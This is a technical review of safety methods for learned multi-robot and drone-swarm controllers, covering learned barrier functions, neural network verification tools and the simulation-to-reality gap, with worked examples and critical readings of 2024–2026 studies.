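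Labels from rollouts can still be wrong if the rollout is too short. For most robot models, GCBF+ used 32 steps of 0.03 seconds, or 0.96 seconds. Suppose the two drones in the head-on example are closing at 6.3 m/s, slightly too fast to stop in time. After 0.96 seconds of full braking, they have used 4.2 of the 4.5 metres between them without touching, so the state would be labelled safe. They collide about 0.13 seconds later. The simulated robots in GCBF+ operate at a smaller scale, so this example does not mean that their labels were wrong. In the GCBF+ tests with robots that control their acceleration, the safety rate dropped when the rollout length T was 4 steps. At T = 64, every robot stayed safe and 98% reached their goals.

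### What the theorem says about the trained network

The theorem applies to any h that meets the definition of a barrier function. Training fits a candidate h to that definition only at sampled states, so even a loss of zero would not show that the condition holds between those states.

Zhang and colleagues trained GCBF+ with 8 robots and tested it with up to 1,024. The safety rate stayed above 80% with more than 1,000 robots, which is good for such dense traffic and better than the rival methods achieved. Even so, up to about 200 robots could have collided in a single run. The theorem rules out collisions when its assumptions hold, so at least one of them must have failed. The safety rate alone does not show which. The learned h may not be a valid barrier in crowds, the policy may break the condition, some robots may start outside the safe set, or the time steps may be too coarse.

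Crowding is a likely cause. In the two-dimensional training runs, 8 robots started at random positions in a square 4 units wide, so each had on average about 0.3 others within its sensing range of 0.5 units. In the densest test, with 1,024 robots in a square 8 units wide, each had about 12. The definition also covers denser neighbourhoods, since roughly 90 robots can fit within sensing range without overlapping, but training runs with 8 robots cannot include examples of these.

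The results were much better when 1,024 robots had more room. In a square 32 units wide with 128 obstacles, where robots were only about twice as dense as in training, over 98% reached their goals without a collision. These robots had simple dynamics, which also helps. Still, the learned barrier seems to work well with more robots but less well when they are packed more densely. A safety claim for a method like this should therefore state a maximum density as well as a maximum number of robots.

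GCBF+ does not solve deadlock either. When robots were packed more densely, fewer reached their goals, which the researchers attribute to the nominal controller, since it cannot resolve deadlocks. In one test with 1,024 robots, about 90% arrived within ten times the time the nominal controller needed when it ignored collisions, and the rest took longer or never arrived.

In hardware tests, the team flew six Crazyflies that swapped places across a circle. They had no collisions in 32 trials, which is encouraging, but that is far too few trials to establish a low collision rate. External base stations provided the drones' positions, and a laptop computed all the commands 50 times a second. Eight further trials with large obstacles also had no failures, but the computer simulated the LiDAR readings from the drones' known positions. These flights therefore test the policy's decisions on real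 aircraft, but not onboard sensing, onboard computing or independent operation.

Checking a learned barrier over a whole region of states is a separate task from training it. The developers write that it is "difficult, if not impossible" to formally verify that the trained networks always keep the system safe, because the computation needed to check a neural network can grow extremely fast as the network gets larger.

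### DGPPO: a barrier without a model

*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) presents DGPPO, which, unlike GCBF+, does not need equations for the robots' motion or a nominal controller that can already reach the goal. DGPPO learns by trial and error in a simulator that it treats as a black box, and it is formulated in discrete time.

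DGPPO gets its barrier from the policy. Let c(x) measure how badly state x violates the safety constraints, with values above zero meaning unsafe. The barrier is the worst value that lies ahead if the robots keep following the present policy:

B(x) = the largest value of c from now on

B has the opposite sign convention to h, so B ≤ 0 means safe. The worst value still ahead can only stay the same or fall as time passes, so B is a valid barrier for the states from which the policy stays safe. This turns the hard problem of designing a barrier into a prediction problem, for which reinforcement learning already has good tools.

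The policy must then satisfy

B(next state) ≤ (1 − k)·B(present state)

With the team's choice of k = 0.3, a robot may use up at most 30% of its remaining safety margin in one step. If k were above 1, the rule would let a robot cross into unsafe states, and policies trained with k = 1.2 were unsafe. Training changes the policy to reduce violations where the rule fails, and improves task performance where the rule holds. Because training does not pull the policy towards a filtered nominal command, it avoids the short-sightedness that causes robots to deadlock when filters are used.

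With 3 robots in seven simulated tasks, DGPPO had safety rates close to 100% and performed its tasks about as well as methods that largely ignored safety. It used the same settings for every task, while competing methods needed different penalty weights for different tasks. Results were similar with 5 and 7 robots on one of the tasks. Replacing the learned barrier B with the constraint measure c lowered the safety rate on another task by about 15%. This supports learning the barrier, although seven robots is still a small group.

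The mathematical guarantee again applies to an exact B, and the network only approximates it. The multi-robot version also assumes that each robot can work out its worst future violation from what it currently senses. A fast robot just outside sensor range could break that assumption. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety requires the condition to hold at all states and that this is hard to achieve by learning. They also leave random disturbances, which outdoor drones face constantly, to future work.

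### Filters in training and filters in flight

Some systems learn a policy first and put a barrier filter around it. *LEARN* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites GLAS, an earlier system combining an imitation-trained policy with a safety filter, which runs 40 times a second on a Crazyflie drone. It notes that such filters must run fast enough to keep their guarantees and typically assume full knowledge of obstacles' positions and shapes. A tiny drone with a few short-range distance sensors lacks that knowledge.

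LEARN therefore uses the filter only during training. In the simulator, a hand-made barrier filter computes a safe correction to each of the policy's commands, using the same stopping-distance formula as the head-on example. The policy loses reward for differing from the corrected command, for getting close to the edge of the safe set, and for reaching states where the filter has no solution. The real drones run only the trained policy, so nothing overrides an unsafe command in flight.

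Training with the filter nevertheless improves the policy. In simulated trials with eight drones swapping sides through a field of obstacles, all eight arrived without a collision in 48% of runs, compared with 14% for a policy trained without the barrier terms. When Chiu and colleagues applied the barrier terms from the start of training instead of only in the later stages, drones rarely hit each other, but the share of incomplete runs rose from 24% to 63%. With 24 drones, the standard policy's success rate for whole runs fell to 6%.

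Six real Crazyflies flew indoors and outdoors with all sensing and computing on board, a much harder hardware test than the GCBF+ flights. The team reports "near zero" collision rates for them, which is impressive for a processor with 192 kilobytes of memory. But the failures in simulation show that the trained controller did not retain any barrier guarantee.

Vamsi and colleagues keep the filter running in operation and learn everything it needs: the vehicle's dynamics, the nominal controller and the barrier. They label a state safe if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres would avoid a collision over the next 1.5 seconds. Unlike GCBF+ labels, these depend on what the vehicle can do rather than on how good the current policy is. They differ more from purely geometric labels as speed increases. Below 1 m/s, only 0.3% of the states outside obstacles were labelled unsafe, compared with 4.4%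 above 4 m/s.

The filter always enforces the actuator limits and relaxes the learned barrier conditions, with a penalty, if it cannot meet both. It therefore always finds a command that the motors can carry out, and it did so at all 74,590 control steps in the racing tests. This guarantee does not extend to safety, which remains approximate because the filter may relax the barrier conditions and the barrier itself may be wrong. To reduce the second risk, the team required h to stay above 0.2 instead of 0. In a held-out sample, the network classified 1.7% of the unsafe states as safe with a threshold of 0, and none with a threshold of 0.2.

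In the racing simulation at 4 m/s, the learned filter cut the planner's unsafe runs from 12 in 200 to none. Successful runs hardly changed, from 168 to 169, but stalled runs rose from 20 to 31, so the filter in effect turned crashes into stops. That trade is good for a car on a track but worse for a drone with a low battery. The test also involved a single vehicle among fixed obstacles, so it provides little evidence about robots that react to one another.

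| Method | Source of the barrier | Does a barrier filter run in operation? | Largest group in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCBF+ | Network trained on rollout labels | No, the policy imitates one | 1,024 |
| DGPPO | Network that predicts the policy's worst violation | No, the policy learns to meet the condition | 7 |
| LEARN | Hand-made formula | No, only in training | 24 |
| Neural integral barrier | Network trained on emergency manoeuvres | Yes | 1 |

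### Are unproved barriers worth having?

The main criticism of learned barriers is that they are described as proven safe without a proof, and this criticism has some merit. Xie and colleagues, for example, claim "formal safety guarantees" for a neural barrier that they train on sampled states. Their framework also assumes that communication has no delay and that there is a controller that can keep each robot safe. The guarantee follows if the learned barrier is valid, but a low training loss does not prove that it is.

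The alternatives also have problems. A policy trained only on rewards has no proof either, and it usually did worse in the comparisons above. Hand-made barriers have proofs, but the racing car example shows that a proof guarantees little when the model is wrong, and the limit-aware barrier kept robots safe largely by preventing them from reaching their destinations. For slow robots with simple dynamics and plenty of space, a hand-made barrier is probably still the better choice, because engineers can check every assumption behind it. The case for learning gets stronger as the dynamics become more complicated.

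Assessors can also check a learned barrier for errors before any robots collide. They can sample new states and count how often the barrier condition fails, or how often the network marks a state as safe when a collision is unavoidable, and look for the densities and speeds at which these errors increase. These counts can expose a weak barrier, but they are test evidence and cover only the kinds of states sampled. A safety case can use the theorem only if someone has shown that, throughout the stated operating conditions, the trained barrier is valid and the robots obey it.

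## Can a learned multi-robot controller be proved safe in advance?

Sampling cannot show that a learned barrier is valid at every state. Researchers try to show this with neural network verification, which calculates what a trained network can output over a whole range of inputs at once. So far this works for small networks and simple models of motion, but it is still far from working for a swarm policy on real drones.

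A complete proof supports a claim of this form:

For every starting state in the set S, if the robots move as the model M describes and the policy π steers them, no two robots ever collide.

S might be every pair of positions in a 10-metre square, and M might be a set of equations of motion with a limit on sensor error. The policy π is one fixed set of weights, so retraining the network means proving the claim again.

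### A two-neuron example

Suppose two robots face each other in a corridor. Each runs the same tiny network, which sets its forward speed v in metres per second from the gap d in metres:

v = ReLU(d − 1) − ReLU(d − 2)

A ReLU is a common type of artificial neuron that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. These robots stop at gaps of 1 metre or less and drive at 1 m/s at gaps above 2 metres, and in between their speed rises steadily with the gap. This is easy to see from the formula, but nobody can read a network of thousands of neurons that way. Suppose, then, that a program has to prove that their speed v never exceeds 1.2 m/s for any gap from 0 to 3 metres.

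The crudest method bounds each neuron separately. The first neuron outputs between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so v must lie between −1 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is loose because it combines the first neuron's output at a gap of 3 metres with the second's output at a gap of 2 metres or less, which cannot occur at the same time.

Linear bounds do better because they keep track of d. If a ReLU's input z can range from a negative value ℓ to a positive value u, its output lies between

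αz and u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. Here the first neuron outputs at most 2d/3, and the second outputs at least α(d − 2). With α = 2/3,

v ≤ 2d/3 − 2(d − 2)/3 = 4/3

This is still above 1.2, so the result is inconclusive. The remaining slack comes from neurons that are on for some gaps in the range and off for others, because one straight line is a poor fit for their bent output function.

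The remedy is to split the range in half:

- **From 0 to 1.5 metres**, the second neuron is always off and the first outputs at most 0.5, so v ≤ 0.5.
- **From 1.5 to 3 metres**, the first neuron is always on and outputs exactly d − 1. The second outputs at least d − 2, so v ≤ (d − 1) − (d − 2) = 1.

The program has now proved that v is at most 1 m/s for every gap in the range, but not that the robots avoid collisions. If the robots choose a new speed every half second, they never come closer than 1 metre, provided they start farther apart than that. If they choose only once a second, two robots 2 metres apart both drive at 1 m/s for a full second and collide. The network and its speed bound are the same in both cases, so a collision proof also has to include the robots' motion.

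### What the ACAS Xu proofs covered

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises when and how sharply to turn. Its original version looked up this advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which is large for avionics. Researchers compressed the table into 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, that take up a few megabytes. In 2017 a Stanford team checked these networks with a new solver, Reluplex, and made them the standard test for neural network verification.

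The proofs were about the advice itself, for example that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Each successful proof held for every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated ranges.

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) places ACAS Xu among the benchmarks that test a controller in isolation from the vehicle's dynamics. Showing that the controller gives sensible advice at each moment does not prove that the aircraft will stay apart. The properties checked also leave out sensor errors and aircraft that respond late, and each network handles only one intruder.

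The Stanford team also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, for every network. The difficulty comes from the number of on-off patterns. A network with 300 neurons has 2^300 of them, or about 10^90, although many never occur and a good solver can dismiss huge numbers of them together.

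### Verification tools in 2026

Many current verifiers rely on linear bounds and splitting, as in the corridor example. One of the strongest is α,β-CROWN, and the α in its name refers to the adjustable slopes. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how control engineers can use it. It typically works in three stages:

1. It searches for a counterexample by moving a large batch of trial inputs towards a violation.
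2. If it finds none, it bounds the whole input range in one pass, working backwards from the output. This takes about as long as calculating a gradient in training.
3. If the bound is inconclusive, it splits the range and bounds the parts, tens of thousands at a time on a graphics processor.

The tool returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown". It can save time by splitting the input that loosens the bound most instead of the one with the widest range.

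The tool accepts any calculation built from operations it supports, including multiplication and trigonometric functions, so engineers can combine the policy, the equations of motion and a barrier function into a single function to verify. The ACAS Xu proofs did not do this. However, the tutorial's worked control examples have only one or two state variables.

Training can also make a network easier to verify. In certified training, the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the bounds directly, which works because the bounds depend smoothly enough on the weights. For a drone flying in a vertical plane, this produced a network that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

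### Robots that react to each other

Verifying a team is harder than verifying a single robot because each robot has to avoid others that are also making decisions. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) shows why the obvious approach, computing forward reachable sets, fails. These sets contain all the positions the robots could be in after one step, two steps and so on, and the verifier checks whether robots collide in any of them.

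In one example, a robot steers around a stationary robot, passing on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others. Verifiers usually enclose the possible positions in a convex shape, one with no dents or holes, because such shapes are easy to compute with. Any convex shape that contains both routes also contains the space between them, where the stationary robot is. The method therefore reports a possible collision, although none of the simulated paths has one. Splitting the starting positions into smaller sets would help, but any set that included both left-passing and right-passing positions would still have this problem.

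A backward calculation starts from the collision states and finds every state that leads to one of them in a single step. If all of those states are already collisions, robots that start apart will still be apart after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step, as long as they stay within the stated set of states. This method proved safety in the example with the stationary robot.

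When both robots move, they can collide anywhere on the map, so the backward set in map coordinates would be the whole map. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the position of one robot relative to the other. A solver finds how far the dangerous relative positions extend in each of several directions, and these limits define a polygon that encloses them. Each calculation is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with an on-off variable for every ReLU neuron whose state is uncertain. The method requires networks with piecewise linear neurons and robots whose motion is linear and advances in fixed time steps.

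The main test involved two simulated robots with crossing routes. Their networks imitated Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, a hand-written rule under which each robot does part of the avoiding. The imitation error was small, but Dong and colleagues could not verify that the pair was safe everywhere. Collisions were possible from some positions, at least with the assumed sensor error of up to a robot's radius (half a unit) in each coordinate. Computing the dangerous region took about 11 seconds, and the robots could then check against it in flight in 1.4 milliseconds.

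For larger teams, the method checks every pair separately. Each check still accounts for the other robots, because each policy receives every robot's position and the solver allows the others to be anywhere in the stated set. With ten robots and policies that had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, each pair took about 320 seconds. Checking all 45 pairs would take about four hours in sequence, or a few minutes in parallel with enough computers. But the researchers had not trained these ten robots to avoid each other, so the test measured computing time and did not produce a safe ten-robot controller.

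Several features of the model also limit what such a proof would mean for real robots:

- **Momentum.** In the main test, robots could change velocity instantly. The team also ran the calculation for robots that control their acceleration, which took about 10 seconds. However, no policy can pass the one-step test if the stated set includes two such robots that are already too close and too fast to stop.
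- **Time steps.** The method looks for collisions only at the end of each step, and in the main test a robot could move by its own diameter along each axis in one step. Two robots could cut the corner around each other and touch in between.
- **Information.** Every robot sees the whole team. Dong and colleagues leave local observations to future work.

### Proving that a learned barrier is valid

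A learned barrier function, h, can also be used to prove safety. Commands usually enter the equations of motion linearly, so the best command for meeting the barrier condition is at a corner of the range the motors allow. Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier test only those corners. For every state in a box, the verifier must show that either h is negative or one of the corners satisfies the condition. It must also confirm that h is negative in every unsafe state.

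Passing these checks proves that a safe command always exists, which is enough if a safety filter chooses the commands. A policy that runs without a filter, such as GCBF+'s, would need a stronger proof that its own commands always meet the condition.

The checks can be exact or approximate. A barrier made of ReLUs consists of flat pieces, each with a constant gradient, so an exact method can check it piece by piece. Smooth neurons such as tanh don't produce flat pieces, but general solvers such as dReal can check the full nonlinear formula to within a small tolerance, although they are slow.

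Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, replace the formula with linear bounds on the barrier, its gradient and the dynamics. They split the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and keep splitting those where the bounds are inconclusive. The approximation is always on the cautious side, so a barrier that passes is valid for the model, although a valid barrier might take too long to pass. The team verified a barrier for each of six problems on an old consumer graphics card:

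| Neurons in hidden layers | Regions examined | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | Not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | Not applicable |

The speed-up over dReal is more than 300-fold in the two cases where both finished. The last row is less encouraging for multi-robot use, because one of the smaller networks needed over three million regions, so network size is not the only difficulty. The number of state variables also matters, and each of the six problems involved a single system rather than a team.

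A barrier can also be proved valid without equations of motion. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) record where a system goes in one step from many sampled states and use those states as the corners of triangles. They require the barrier condition to hold at each corner with a margin proportional to the triangle's size. If the system's response cannot vary faster than a known rate, this margin ensures that the condition also holds at every state inside the triangle.

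The demonstrations have only two state variables, and the computation required would grow quickly with more. Describing the relative position and velocity of two robots on a floor takes four variables. At 100 grid points per variable, that means 100 million points, compared with 10,000 for two variables. The engineer also needs a trustworthy limit on how fast the response can vary, and estimating that limit from data makes the proof depend on sampling again.

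A related method builds the barrier condition into the controller. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, add a final stage to the network that replaces any command violating the condition with one that satisfies it. This removes the need to prove that the policy obeys the barrier, but the barrier itself must already be known to be valid.

### Can the proof grow with the team?

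Graph barriers such as GCBF+ are harder to verify because each robot's input includes the relative positions and velocities of its neighbours. For a robot on a floor with ten neighbours, that is 40 numbers. Halving each of their ranges once divides the input space into about a trillion boxes. Verifiers can skip many of these splits, but the work could still grow quickly as neighbours are added.

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, keep the problem small by limiting how many neighbours a robot considers and checking one robot at a time. Each robot i has a learned barrier h_i, which must satisfy

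dh_i/dt ≥ Σ_j μ_ij·h_j

where the sum covers the robot and its current neighbours, and the weights μ_ij for the neighbours are never negative. If all the barriers are non-negative and h_i reaches zero, the right-hand side is at least zero, so h_i cannot fall any further. Each robot also has a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that must shrink over time. The proof therefore covers liveness too.

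The verifier works with discrete time steps and a learned model of the dynamics, so the barrier condition must hold with an additional margin of

½T(L_h·L_x + L_h′)M + L_h·ε

T is the time step, and M is the fastest the robot's state can change. L_h, L_h′ and L_x limit how sharply the barrier, its rate of change and the robot's motion can vary. ε is the error of the learned model. Including these errors makes the proof much more relevant to real robots. But the team takes ε to be the largest error found on a grid of sample points, which does not by itself bound the error between those points.

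Training and verification alternate for up to 100 rounds. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the team adds 20 slightly altered copies of it to the training data and trains again. The simulated tests used four wheeled robots moving in formation past three obstacles, and a line of four vehicles.

Zhou and colleagues say that engineers can reuse the certificates for larger systems without verifying them again, but the theorem does not seem to support this as written. It requires a map that sends each robot in the new system to a different robot in the verified one, with matching neighbours and dynamics. Such a map cannot exist if the new system has more robots. A proof for one local neighbourhood could probably carry over to a large team made of identical neighbourhoods, but proving this would require a different theorem. The tests with four robots do not establish whether the certificates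 can be reused for larger systems.

### The tools on an unfamiliar vehicle

Verification tools do well on benchmarks that their developers know. Kessler and colleagues tried them on a simulated drone modelled on the gliding seed of the Javan cucumber. Swarms of such drones could drift while measuring weather or pollution, steering by shifting their centre of mass. The study covered one drone in two dimensions without turbulence. The drone's neural network had only 11 hidden neurons and learned to imitate a conventional controller that steered the drone along a sloping line.

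The team wanted to prove that the drone would eventually stay close to the line from any starting state. No available tool could handle the whole problem, so they split it in two. They used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, to check the network's commands without modeling the drone's dynamics. They then used CORA, a tool for computing reachable sets, for an analysis that included the dynamics but covered only 20 seconds of flight.

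One property the team checked with Marabou was whether the network always pitches the drone down when it is far enough above the line. For the ordinary network, Marabou could prove this only for distances of 46 units or more. Training the network to resist small input changes cut that distance to 30 units, and the best of the other training methods cut it to 27. For every network, Marabou could prove the matching property below the line only for distances of 42 units or more. Horizontal positions in the model ranged only from about 0.5 to 42 units, so the team acknowledges that these guarantees are too weak to be useful.

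CORA gave a more useful result, proving that the drone with the more robust network would be within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds. It could not prove this for the ordinary network. But the proof let only the starting height vary and fixed the other five state variables. When the team let more of them vary, the computed sets grew until the calculation failed. Even with simplified equations, some runs took over eight hours.

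Most of the difficulty here came from the aerodynamics, since the network was tiny. The team also had practical problems with the software. CORA could not rescale inputs as the training method required, so they had to add layers to the network, and the study needed three programming languages.

### Coverage, scale and realism

The main argument for verification is that it can cover cases that testing misses. Li and colleagues hold that testing alone cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical controllers need. In the crossing-robot example, the networks closely matched the rule they imitated, but the verifier still identified a region where the robots might collide. That region contained every dangerous position found in two million random simulations and extended beyond them. Some of the extra area may be a false alarm, because the region also includes harmless positions, but an engineer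 would want to investigate it before flight.

Verification is NP-complete, so nobody can promise that the method will give an answer for the next network. Critics cite this result to argue that the method does not scale, but it concerns the worst case, and the ACAS Xu proofs and the barrier proofs in the table were completed despite it. For robot teams, the number of state variables and the complexity of the motion have been at least as much of a problem as the number of neurons. Faster computers will help, but each neighbour adds several variables, so proofs about small neighbourhoods look more promising than proofs about whole swarms.

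It is harder to answer the objection that a proof concerns a model rather than a vehicle. This objection is most serious for robots that steer by camera. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) acknowledge that a guarantee holds only to the extent that the sensor model is faithful. Kochenderfer and Barrett also worked on Reluplex.

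Their verifier needs a model of what the camera would see from each position, so they train a network to produce the images. The network's adjustable inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so they can state which conditions a proof covers. They tested the verifier on a single vehicle that must brake in time. They counted a group of starting states as decided if the verifier either proved the group safe or found a failure in it. In a greyscale version of the test with an older image model, the best previous verifier had left 38% of the possible starting states undecided. The new verifier decided all of them, and it decided over 80% in a colour version that nobody had verified before.

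This problem was largely out of reach a few years ago, so progress has been fast. However, Akinwande and colleagues trained the new image model on simulated camera images, so even a perfect match would only show that the vehicle is safe in the simulator.

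## What changes between the simulator and the real robots?

A controller that never collides in a simulator may still collide on real robots, because no simulator exactly reproduces their motors, sensors and radios or the air around them. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how the controller behaves in the two settings. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this loss of performance from the physical mismatch that causes it. Engineers can never eliminate the mismatch, but a controller that tolerates it may lose very little performance. Even a small mismatch can greatly reduce performance if the controller has learned to exploit an error in the simulated physics.

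### How small differences cause collisions

Delay is the easiest difference to put a number on. The two drones in the earlier head-on example could safely close at up to 6 m/s, provided that both started braking immediately. If they start τ seconds late, they first cover vτ metres at their full closing speed v. That distance and the v²/8 metres they need for braking must both fit into the 4.5 metres between them:

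vτ + v²/8 ≤ 4.5

With a delay of half a second, this holds up to v = √40 − 2, or about 4.3 m/s. Drones that kept to the old limit of 6 m/s would collide at 4.9 m/s. The same calculation gives the effect of other differences:

| Difference from the ideal case | Highest safe closing speed |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 m/s |
| Brakes 20% weaker | 5.4 m/s |
| Half a second of delay | 4.3 m/s |
| Gap 3 metres shorter than it seems | 3.5 m/s |
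| One second of delay | 3.2 m/s |
| Gap 3 metres shorter and half a second of delay | 2.0 m/s |

These figures are realistic for cheap outdoor drones. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight drones with low-power radios, and messages took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on average to arrive. They allowed for a GPS error of 1.5 metres per drone, so two errors in opposite directions could make a gap look 3 metres longer than it is. Braking gets weaker as battery voltage falls, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model batteries.

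A drone can sometimes brake on time even when a message arrives late, because it can estimate its neighbour's current position by assuming that the neighbour kept its course and speed. The estimate is wrong when the neighbour has just turned or braked. A lost message has the same effect as a delay that lasts until the next one arrives.

The delay a swarm can tolerate depends on its speed. *RVC-NMPC* (2025) simulated four fast drones under a conventional controller. They coped with delays of up to 50 milliseconds, but collisions rose significantly when delays exceeded 100 milliseconds and updates came fewer than ten times a second. Chiu and colleagues cut the message rate from 50 to 5 per second in simulations of their policy for tiny drones. Eight drones swapping sides all arrived safely in 51% of runs at the higher rate and 49% at the lower. They flew at about half a metre per second, so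 a neighbour moved only about 10 centimetres between messages at the lower rate.

Sensor noise is hard to simulate accurately. Many simulators add independent random errors to each reading, and a policy can learn to average these out. Real errors often persist from one reading to the next, and depth cameras lose data at the edges of objects. Averaging fixes neither problem, so a policy may keep steering a drone towards a branch that the camera has placed 10 centimetres too far to the left.

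Real sensors can also detect objects that the simulated ones miss. In Chiu and colleagues' simulator, the distance sensors could not detect other drones. The team therefore reset a real sensor's reading to "nothing within 2 metres" whenever a neighbour was in view. This makes the readings match the training data, but it may also hide a pillar next to the neighbour.

Many training simulators leave out downwash. Kiran, Ayanian and Breuer (2025), in *Influence of Static and Dynamic Downwash Interactions on Multi-Quadrotor Systems*, measured it by mounting two Crazyflies on a rig with their motors at hover power. With the drones 13 centimetres apart vertically, the lower one produced only 65% of its normal thrust, while the upper one kept 90%. In free flight, without any correction, the lower drone would fall about 15 centimetres in 0.3 seconds. When the drones were about 6.5 centimetres out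 of line, the uneven flow also tended to tip the lower one over. Training without downwash does not teach a policy to avoid flying one drone under another, and the lower drone could drop into a third.

The loss of thrust nearly disappeared once the drones were about 62 centimetres apart vertically or 12 centimetres apart sideways. This fits the safety zone that *Multi-UAV Deployment in Obstacle-Cluttered Environments with LOS Connectivity* (2025) places around each Crazyflie, an ellipsoid 60 centimetres tall and 24 centimetres wide. Larger drones need larger zones. If the effect scales with the size of the drone, a drone five times as big would disturb the air up to about 3 metres below it.

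Robots of the same model also differ from each other. The eight drones in the outdoor tests had identical hardware, software and settings. In the first phase of flights, the longest broadcast times logged were 0.89 and 0.97 seconds for two of the drones, and between 0.58 and 0.64 seconds for the other six. Phillips and colleagues did not find out why. Such differences matter for shared policies, because each robot has learned to expect neighbours that respond exactly as it does.

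Safety features can also widen the gap. Real robots often slow to a stop after losing contact for too long, or refuse to cross a virtual wall, but Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulators almost never include these behaviours. If a drone stops itself in the middle of a moving formation, its followers may face a situation they never encountered in training.

### Measuring, randomizing and simplifying

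The most direct remedy is to measure the real robot and correct the simulator. Sun, Li and colleagues did this for single drones in *E2E-Fly* (2026). They weighed the drones, ran the motors on a test stand to relate throttle to thrust, and used a digital model to estimate how hard each drone is to turn. To find the delay, they sent a sudden turn command to the real drone and the simulated one, then added delay to the simulator until the two responses matched. The delay was about 90 milliseconds when a ground computer ran the policy and under 30 milliseconds when the drone ran it. In the head-on example, delays of 90 and 30 milliseconds reduce the safe closing speed to about 5.7 and 5.9 m/s, respectively. The larger danger is that a policy trained without the delay may overcorrect and make the drone oscillate or go out of control.

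Some measurements matter far more than others. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used *AirGym*, a platform for training single drones and moving the policies to hardware, to test how changes to a simulated drone affected its hovering. The drone still recovered almost perfectly from a disturbance when it had 25% more rotational inertia, slower actuators, weaker turning forces or a 20-millisecond delay in sensing its own rotation. But when the throttle setting for hovering was wrong by 20%, it settled 64 centimetres too low or 43 centimetres too high. In a swarm with layers 60 centimetres apart, settling that low could put a drone in the layer below.

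Measurements go out of date as motors wear and batteries age, and measuring every robot in a large swarm takes a lot of work. Chiu and colleagues had no precise model of each drone, so they relied on domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physical parameters and noise during training so that the policy has to work for a range of possible robots. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) treats the choice between measurement and randomization as a question of budget, since each real test run can either sharpen the estimate of the robot or justify a wider range. The choice is harder for swarms because careful measurements of one drone reveal little about how much the others differ.

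It is also unclear how much to randomize. Sun and colleagues warn that too little randomization leaves the policy unprepared for real conditions, while too much makes training slow and difficult. Randomization also varies only what the simulator contains, so varying a drone's mass will not prepare the policy for downwash if the simulated drones do not disturb the air.

AirGym's outdoor tests give an idea of how much randomization can help. A single drone flew a figure of eight in a moderate breeze, using a policy trained either with or without random forces and timing errors:

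| Speed | Relative tracking error without / with randomization | Success rate without / with randomization |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 0.073 / 0.043 | 30% / 60% |
| 2.5 m/s | 0.110 / 0.082 | 20% / 50% |

The error fell by 41% at the lower speed and by about 25% at the higher one, but half the faster flights still failed. The errors exclude drift in the drone's own estimate of its position, which it gets from a camera and motion sensors. Excluding drift is fair when judging the controller, but two drones in a swarm could each follow their planned paths perfectly and still collide because their position estimates had drifted apart.

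Huang and colleagues also threw balls and cubes at the drone at 10 to 15 m/s, and it avoided them in over 90% of more than 20 trials. In their simulations, three policies trained on slower balls avoided balls at 10 m/s in only 21% to 35% of episodes. The two results are hard to compare because the physical throws may have been easier to dodge, or the policy may have been a different one. Policies can also do badly outside their training conditions. In simulation, those trained only on cubes, and at lower speeds, avoided balls in 25% of episodes.

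Engineers can also simplify the policy's job so that it depends less on things that are hard to simulate. Depth readings usually transfer better than colour images. The LiDAR-guided swarm's policy commands only velocities, so the flight controller can correct many small errors in thrust before they affect the flight path. But a simplification can hide a hazard. For example, if the simulator treats a drone as a point, the simulation will miss collisions in which a rotor catches on a branch.

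### One drone, twelve legs and an 8-centimetre intrusion

A safety margin has to cover any error that remains after these steps. A test from October 2026 shows how large that error can be. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for one drone in a simple simulator, then ran it without further training in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, together with real flight-controller software.

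Over 100 flights, the drone's deepest intrusion into an obstacle averaged 0.1 millimetres in the first simulator and 18.8 millimetres in Gazebo, where the worst was 97.1 millimetres. The measure of how closely the drone followed its intended velocity differed by only 13% between the two simulators, so a good match in average flying performance did not mean an equally good match in safety.

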